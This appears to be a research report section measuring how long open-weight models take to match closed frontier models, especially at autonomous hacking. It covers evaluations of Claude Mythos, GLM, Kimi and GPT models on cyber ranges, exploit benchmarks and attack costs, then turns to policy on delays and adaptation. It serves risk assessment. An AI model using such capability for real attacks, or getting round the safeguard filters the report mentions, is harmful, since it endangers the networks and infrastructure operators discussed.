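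The comparison of 17 benchmarks that found a longer lag on secret questions measured each benchmark separately instead of using a combined index. It set thresholds on each one, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Across about 110 such crossings, the lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had since grown.

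This comparison required some judgement because many benchmarks lacked results for some important models. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 assessed whether a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first, and the researchers overruled some of its decisions. Several of the "private" benchmarks were also not completely private. But the difference between a lag of four to six months and one of eight to ten is large, and the US government found a similar pattern in a single model.

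CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so an even chance becomes a ten in eleven chance.

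Two of the tests measured software engineering. In SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, models must fix real problems in well-known programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they must rewrite a tool in a different programming language.

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

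GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six percentage points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Z.ai had ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since rewriting a whole tool is different from fixing a fault. Still, the public score alone would have made GLM-5.2 seem much closer to the leaders than the private score did.

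Lags also seem to be longer on unfamiliar kinds of task. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes a September 2026 test of visual reasoning about 60 photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Hacking ability

General scores may be a bad guide to hacking ability, which worries governments. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the AI safety firm Lyptus Research measured a lag of about 5.7 months between open-weight and closed models. Using a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Lyptus collected 291 hacking tasks, worked with ten professional security experts, and estimated how long each task takes a human. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the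 time.

With two million tokens per task, the best closed models had a time horizon of about three hours. Lyptus estimated that this horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The open-weight lag was also 5.7 months, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

Lyptus also found that a larger token budget can matter more than the lag. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could partly make up for an open-weight model's weakness by letting it work longer.

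AISI tested this more directly in a July 2026 study, which ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 tasks. Each task tested a specific skill, such as finding software flaws, attacking websites or breaking codes. Eighteen were set at the level of people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at the level of security workers with one to three years' experience, 19 at three to ten years, and eight at the level of experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

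At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparisons came out the same when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and raised the token limit to 50 million.

The open-weight models did worse on cyber ranges. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

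The published estimate of four to seven months reflects GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, not a margin of error. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the cyber ranges. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long plan. This matters because a human attacker could take over the planning but might not be able to supply the missing skill.

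The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. To compare costs fairly, AISI looked only at tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair with similar results on the narrow tasks | Cost per task solved by both | Cost of a 100-million-token attack run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | about $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | about $85 |
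| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

For the price of one attack run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated runs help most when the model sometimes succeeds and the attacker can recognise a success, for example because a program crashes. They won't help with a step the model can never complete. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so attackers may pay a different price.

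CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model four months older, which matches AISI's result on narrow tasks. CAISI used four public benchmarks, including ExploitBench and a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking competition site.

The latest estimate is longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on its Cyber ECI, a version of the index that covers only hacking. When Epoch AI first used the Cyber ECI, in its review of Mythos Preview, the index combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can build exploits. Open-weight models have been particularly weak at building exploits, as Kimi K3's failure to reach code execution shows, so an index that concentrates on exploits should give a longer lag than AISI's broader mix of tasks.

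### From a data centre to a gaming card

A downloadable model can still need expensive machines. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 can run privately on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, and thinks this is enough to change attackers' behaviour. Before GLM-5.2, a criminal who wanted the best AI help had to use a closed model and risk being discovered by the company that ran it, whereas nobody monitors a model on a rented or private machine.

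The main estimate for ordinary hardware is still Epoch AI's from August 2025, which put models small enough to run on one gaming card six to twelve months behind the frontier. The September 2026 index scores suggest that small models are not catching up any faster. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, scored 136.8 in August 2025, 7.6 months after the release of the first closed model above that level. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, scored 145.0 in April 2026, almost exactly twelve months after the release of o3, the first closed model to reach that level.

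Two models are too few to establish a trend, and gpt-oss-20b's score is especially uncertain. The Qwen model's weights take up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would have to be compressed to fit on a card with 32 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 17.5 gigabytes, but compression can make a model less accurate. About a year therefore seems a reasonable estimate for general ability. Nobody seems to have measured the lag on home machines separately for hacking.

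### Errors in the estimates

Most of these estimates leave out withheld models, so they understate the lag whenever the best closed model is withheld. This is their most serious problem for the study of withheld capabilities. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, and outsiders can rarely run benchmarks on a model they cannot use. Mythos Preview does not appear among the 13 successive leaders in Epoch AI's September data, although Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February. CAISI, which had access to Mythos Preview, measured its ExploitBench score at 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

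A developer that withholds a model therefore gets a longer head start than the published lag, because the head start also includes the time before an equally good model goes on sale. Open-weight developers may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the lag between companies, but attackers could not download those models either.

Training for benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others, so it warns that its index may understate the gap. Tests that have become too easy have a similar effect. On one set of school mathematics problems, CAISI measured 97.8% for GLM-5.2 and 95% for Mythos Preview, but the problems are too easy for these scores to be a good comparison of the two models.

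Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI did not use special prompts or other adjustments to get the best out of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with the weights would have time to try such adjustments, and even small ones can matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

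A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Researchers with private test questions often avoid sending them to the model's developer and use another provider, which may run the model badly without their noticing. This could explain part of the eight-to-ten-month lag on private benchmarks, but not GLM-5.2's weakness on PortBench, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

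Averages can also hide the abilities that matter most to defenders. Kimi K3's entire ExploitBench score came from incomplete exploits, and a modest improvement on the last step could make them usable attacks. Frontier progress is also uneven. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests all predate April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result does not show whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps as quickly.

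### Whether the lag has changed

The lag in general capability fell substantially between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 and has not clearly fallen since. Epoch AI's two averages, three months and four months, differ by less than the uncertainty in the first, and Epoch AI changed its method between them. Under the strict rule, the four open-weight models from 2025 in the table above were on average 4.1 months behind, and the four from 2026 were 5.5 months behind. Most of that increase comes from DeepSeek-R1, without which the 2025 average is 5.1 months. An error of two points in a score can also shift a single model's lag by almost two months.

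The private benchmarks suggest more strongly that the gap has widened since January 2025, but they depend on fewer results and more judgement. DeepSeek-R1 came out just after a new method had given closed models a sudden advantage, and DeepSeek copied that method unusually fast, so the slower pace afterwards may be a return to normal. A developer planning in late 2026 could reasonably expect an open-weight model to match the general ability of its own model about half a year after release, give or take several months.

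The evidence that the lag has shortened is better for hacking, though it comes mainly from one institute, AISI. It found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. AISI used similar tests both times, so the comparison is fairer than comparing figures from different groups. But it published few details of the 2025 tests, and the 2026 range depends on one model.

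Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months does not show that the lag has grown again, because its index gives more weight to building exploits. But it gives no sign of a further fall either. Open-weight developers may have needed longer to match April's large jump than the smaller improvements before it. Repeating AISI's tests on GLM-5.3 would help settle this. A lag above seven months on the same tasks would mean that the 2026 improvement had not lasted.

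## Claude Mythos in 2026: who matched it, and when

The average lags mostly exclude withheld models. Claude Mythos Preview provides better evidence about withheld models because several testers compared it with its rivals as they appeared.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. More than 40 organisations received it to check and repair their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, joined Anthropic in Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, the company wanted safeguards against the model's most dangerous abilities before any general release. But Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for such dangers, said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Some of the delay might have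 happened even without the safety concerns.

Graham told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human bug hunters would struggle to spot. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest public model at the time, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview could also write exploits. In Anthropic's tests, it reproduced a flaw and built a demonstration attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

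The British institute AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, a level no model could manage before April 2025. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access. The test ranges had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

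### Three models with similar names

Anthropic has used the Mythos name for more than one model, and the answer to who matched Mythos depends on which one is meant.

Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview, the April model, on 9 June. Access to both was restricted. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly stronger at hacking. Anthropic reported that it scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks from the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

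Fable 5, the filtered version for general use, was released the same day as Mythos 5. The public therefore waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. The filters still withheld the hacking ability, though anyone who got around them could use it.

Mythos Preview also came in two versions. AISI's first results were for an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training was complete. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI identifies this newer checkpoint as the version that Anthropic's partners received. The early checkpoint's widely quoted three out of ten on The Last Ones therefore understates the capability Anthropic was withholding.

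### GPT-5.5, three weeks later

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies.

On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. But it did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

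The comparison looked less close in May. AISI now reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in six. That difference could be luck, since a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favour would occur about 18% of the time if the two models were equally good. But Mythos Preview also did better on the second range, Cooling Tower, where it succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 failed all ten.

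GPT-5.5 may have been the first rival model to match Mythos, but Anthropic and OpenAI were both still limiting who could use their models for hacking. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with strict safeguards and gave less restricted versions only to defenders it had vetted.

### Why the two models looked equal

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found two reasons why some people had thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some early comparisons used the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks were also saturated, meaning the best models already scored close to the maximum.

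Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Any good model can solve 90 of them, five are faulty and impossible to solve, and five are hard. A model that solves all five hard tasks scores 95% and one that solves only two scores 92%, so they look almost equal. On a new test of only hard tasks, they might score 100% and 40%.

AISI's own short tasks were no longer hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. The six hardest would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit on the text it could process. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

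The best models scored further below the maximum on newer benchmarks. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 41%, a clear difference. On its Cyber ECI, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

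By that measure OpenAI was about four months behind in April, but it seems to have caught up a little sooner. Moonshot was already citing GPT-5.6 Sol as a competitor on 16 July, and the model later scored 76.5% on ExploitBench in tests by Z.ai, far above Mythos Preview's 57%. Different testers measured those two scores, but their results for GLM-5.2 were only 3.4 points apart (21% and 24.4%). The first rival therefore took at most 100 days to match Mythos Preview on exploits.

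### Finding flaws

It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was ever far ahead at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark still hard enough to measure how well models find flaws in source code, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not show that the small models could have found the flaws themselves. But many copies of a cheap model can search different parts of a program at once, which partly makes up for a lower success rate.

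Mythos Preview also found little in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people had already checked with several AI tools. Of the five problems it reported, one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools had. The earlier tools may have been just as good, or curl may have had few flaws left to find.

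Anthropic's partners found many more flaws after April, but they also spent much more on looking, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms, since a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. This advantage saves a lot of human work, but it doesn't establish that finding the flaws was a new ability that rivals had to reproduce.

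It is hard to say when open-weight models caught up at finding software flaws. In August Z.ai announced that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 that it rated high or critical, some of them in the Linux kernel. The total depends on how much code Z.ai searched and how much computing it used, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's count. In AISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2, released in June, only matched models from before Mythos.

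### GLM-5.3 and the exploit gap

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was the first open-weight candidate to get near Mythos on hacking benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives these scores from Z.ai's own testing:

| | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 76.5% | 78.0% |

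GLM-5.3 therefore led on one test and trailed by more than 20 points on the other. CyberGym contains 1,507 old flaws in real programs. The model receives a description of each flaw and must write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input no longer crashes the program after the official repair, which is meant to show that the model triggered the right flaw.

CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, so it doesn't test whether a model can find flaws unaided, though people often cite it for that. Epoch AI also considers the test essentially saturated, partly because some descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 percentage points higher than Mythos 5, or about 11 tasks if Z.ai ran the full set, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The result shows that GLM-5.3 was among the top scorers, but the test could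 no longer show which of them was better.

ExploitBench is the better guide to whether a model can turn a flaw into a serious attack, and GLM-5.3 had clearly not matched Mythos 5 on it. But the model Anthropic withheld in April was Mythos Preview, which scored 57%, only slightly above GLM-5.3's 54.4%. On this benchmark, an open-weight developer had almost reached the April model in a little over four months. However, the overall score doesn't show how many of GLM-5.3's attempts produced a usable attack. Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag was six to seven months. Counting back that far from August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

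The accounts also disagree about which Anthropic model Z.ai tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* names Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5. If Z.ai tested Fable 5 with its filters on, the true gap could be larger.

Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.2 rather than training a new model from scratch. The fine-tuning included training on hacking tasks in controlled environments, and within two months the ExploitBench score more than doubled from 24.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai wanted to make the model better at finding flaws, and that its ability to exploit them improved more than intended. This rapid gain makes it more likely that earlier Chinese models were weak at exploiting flaws partly because they had too little of this training. A developer that already has a strong general model may be able to close much of such a gap in one round of further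 training.

### What Z.ai did with two weeks

Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its paid service but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to use that time to test the model, strengthen its safeguards, and give selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also opened a website for reporting the flaws its models had found, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

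Z.ai was following Anthropic's approach on a much smaller scale. The scanning could help, since a flaw is no longer useful to attackers once a maintainer repairs it. But two weeks is little time for partners to find flaws, write repairs and get users to install them. Stronger safeguards would help less, since Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

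While the company was still withholding the weights of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, it published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a related model with 320 billion. This resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. How much the Flash release weakened the delay depends on how well that model can hack.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August that open-weight models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. His concern is still reasonable, because Z.ai had set the end of the delay in advance, regardless of how many flaws anyone had repaired by then.

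### The Kimi models and whole attacks

Kimi K3 completed one attack in July, on The Last Ones, the range that had made Mythos Preview stand out in April. But it averaged only 17 steps, well below the 22 averaged by even the early Mythos Preview. Moonshot then released the full weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer to Claude Mythos than its predecessor, Kimi K3, had. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model on 23 October and described it as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the last phase of training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

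According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot also withheld some hacking ability. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, while Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

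The public therefore still got most of the improvement. Moonshot's decision to hold back the rest did little to limit what attackers could download, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the released Kimi model. Moonshot acknowledged that its model was still behind the best closed ones.

AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new ranges. The headline finding of AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, was that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the set-up and results:

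| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus software; 23 steps | 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 | 2 of 10 attempts, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack; the machines have current security updates | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
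| Zero Energy | No deliberately planted way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These networks were harder than The Last Ones. On Doing Life, both models had to work around antivirus software on every machine. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers. Kimi did not refuse any requests.

AISI considered the two models comparable but could not rule out modest differences. The results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and for two of ten the range is 3% to 56%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts, and it was almost the same for both models.

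The ranges also had no active defenders, and the institute did not test exploit development separately. Mythos 5 might therefore still be better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at turning difficult flaws into working attacks, as it clearly was compared with GLM-5.3. Moonshot's 81% comes from its own test, so it can't settle whether that advantage remains.

Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, a success rate of three in ten implies about $140 per successful attack on a network like Doing Life, which is still far less than a human expert would charge for the same work.

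### The intervals

The replication interval for Mythos ranges from less than a month to at least seven months, depending on the test and on who has to catch up. Every interval in the table starts on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| End point | Model and date | Months | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, whole attack | GPT-5.5, by 30 April | under 1 | Close to the early checkpoint, probably behind the version partners received |
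| Rival, exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol, by 16 July | at most 3½ | Well above Mythos Preview on ExploitBench |
| Open weights, one finished attack | Kimi K3, late July | about 3½ | Finished the same range, but much less often than Mythos Preview |
| Open weights, exploits | GLM-5.3, weights due around the end of August | almost 5 | Just below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, far below Mythos 5 |
| Open weights, whole attack | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 5 November | 7 | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three ranges |

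The table has no row for finding flaws because nobody can say when another model first matched Mythos at it. If cheaper models could already find most of the same flaws in April, the interval was zero or negative.

The last row is the best single answer for someone worried about misuse, but it relies on an inference. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 and did not run Mythos Preview, the April model, on the new ranges. Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, so a model that matches Mythos 5 should perform about as well as Mythos Preview. An earlier open-weight model might already have reached Mythos Preview's level, so seven months is closer to an upper limit than to an exact figure.

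The interval was shorter for Mythos 5 itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months later, and its weights followed almost two weeks after that. AISI concluded that the usual lag of four to seven months had broadly held despite the large jump in the spring, a question it had left open in July. At least on AISI's ranges, open-weight models reproduced that jump about as quickly as they had reproduced earlier progress on whole attacks.

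Anthropic's private lead was longer, because its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Counting from that date adds six weeks to every interval, although the early version was weaker. Ordinary hardware still cannot run a model that matches Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as large as Kimi K3, so an attacker would have to rent machines or use someone else's service.

### How the forecasts did

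On the day of the announcement, Graham told Axios that other AI companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. They were faster than he predicted. Within a month, GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview at carrying out whole attacks. GPT-5.5 arguably wasn't a match because its exploit scores were lower, but GPT-5.6 Sol had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by mid-July, almost three months before Graham's earliest date.

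Graham might have meant a model with all of Mythos Preview's abilities, sold without special restrictions. No leading US company had released one by July, since OpenAI also restricted its most capable hacking tools. But Graham was warning the security industry how soon others would have these abilities, so the restrictions matter less. The article that carried his forecast also reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model.

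The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after seven months, which is within Graham's range. But he was talking about other companies' releases in general, so a correct date for open weights would be a coincidence.

A simple extrapolation would have done better for open-weight models. Applying AISI's 2025 lag of six to ten months to Mythos Preview in April would have given a match between October 2026 and February 2027. The shorter lag from July gives August to November. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits both ranges, but it is only one case, and its weights came out at the very end of the August to November range.

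Jie Tang made a narrower prediction, that Z.ai would probably rival Fable 5 by the end of the year. GLM-5.3 fell slightly short of this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model completed 34.5% of the tasks on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, compared with 39.5% for Fable 5. Tang's prediction was more accurate than Graham's, since Z.ai came within five percentage points on coding after about two months.

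The newest forecast comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises organisations on computer security. Martin reports that AISI, in December, cited the agency's assessment that the abilities of the best current closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". Those closed models are considerably stronger than Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had just broken into Zero Energy, the range that Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had both failed to break into.

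If the lag of four to seven months holds again, an open-weight model should match the models in AISI's December report between about April and July 2027, or somewhat earlier if the lag is counted from their release. The agency's forecast allows for much slower progress. It would be wrong only if open-weight developers took more than about 13 months from the report, almost twice as long as Moonshot took to publish a match for the model Anthropic withheld in April.

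## The conditions under which a delay produces preparation

Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download the weights of a comparable model. A delay of that length can make people much safer or no safer, depending on how much harm the capability does once it has spread.

### Harm with and without the delay

Let $H_0(s)$ be the monthly harm that attackers would have caused *s* months after the capability spread if nobody had delayed it. Let $H_1(s)$ be the monthly harm they cause *s* months after it spreads following a delay. If the two curves are the same, the delay only postponed the harm. If $H_1$ is lower, the delay produced preparation, and the area between the curves is the harm that preparation prevented.

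Suppose a new hacking model would let criminals do $50 million of damage a month for a year, until everyone had repaired the flaws it could find. If the developer holds the model back for six months and criminals then do the same damage for a year, the total is still $600 million. If companies use the six months to repair most of the flaws and the monthly damage drops to $20 million, the total falls by $360 million.

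Postponing harm has some value in itself, but how much depends on the kind of harm. At a discount rate of 5% a year, postponing that $600 million by six months lowers its present value by only about $14 million. If the harm would otherwise continue indefinitely, like a steady flow of fraud, the delay spares people six months of it. But legitimate users go without the model's benefits in the meantime. The potential harm can even grow during a delay, for example if hospitals connect more old equipment to the internet.

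Nobody can observe $H_0$ after a delay has happened. The best substitute is to compare people who had early access with similar people who did not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes this comparison for the large technology firms in Project Glasswing. The share of these firms' newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The number matters more for this test, because the share can fall when firms disclose more flaws, including some no attacker would have found. The paper also came out in the same month as the first comparable open weights, which was too early to measure harm after the capability spread.

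### Why restriction gets harder

Toner proposed the adaptation buffer as an alternative to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous technology in a few hands indefinitely. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and require safeguards against misuse. Toner thinks each measure may be useful, but not as a way to permanently stop a fixed capability from spreading.

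She compares controls on AI capabilities with controls on uranium. Nuclear controls work because a bomb needs a lot of highly enriched material and few places can make it. If the necessary amount kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on older AI capabilities would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

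Toner favours short delays, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for some months. But she warns that the time gained may be too short, or may disappear if someone finds a technique that makes published models much better at hacking. In Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she contrasted a teenager who can use a new model almost at once with the thousands of infrastructure operators who must work through very old code. She therefore expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually favours defenders. She thinks getting ready-made tools to the people who run water plants matters more than how well the best model can defend a network.

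*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term *adaptation* for reducing the harm from a capability without changing what the AI can do or who has it. Road safety is an example. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars had gained seatbelts and crumple zones without becoming slower, and the public had become less tolerant of drink-driving.

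Bernardi and colleagues, like Toner, think that restricting AI itself gets harder as training gets cheaper. By one estimate they cite, 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3. They add that safeguards can fail, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that knows no virology can help neither a terrorist nor a medical student.

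"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation measures by where they interrupt the path from misuse to damage. *Avoidance* makes the misuse harder or riskier, *defence* stops an attempt from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage when an attempt succeeds.

| | Deceptive emails to a company's staff | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff contact details harder to find | Agree internationally on how to track and prosecute attackers |
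| Defend | Train staff and limit access to secrets | Use AI to find and repair flaws |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones to mislead thieves | Install backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

Some of these measures need much more notice than others, and some work against attacks that nobody has predicted in detail. Backup power helps a hospital regardless of how attackers got into the grid. A software patch protects only against attacks that use the flaw it fixes, but it can reach millions of machines in days.

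People don't always act on a risk, even when they know what to do. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, and measuring the result. They recommend staged releases to give society time for this, but note that effective measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

### When knowledge helps defenders

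Whether a delay helps depends on the weakness that attackers exploit. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied the related question of whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed arguments from software security. Gokaslan, for instance, said that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

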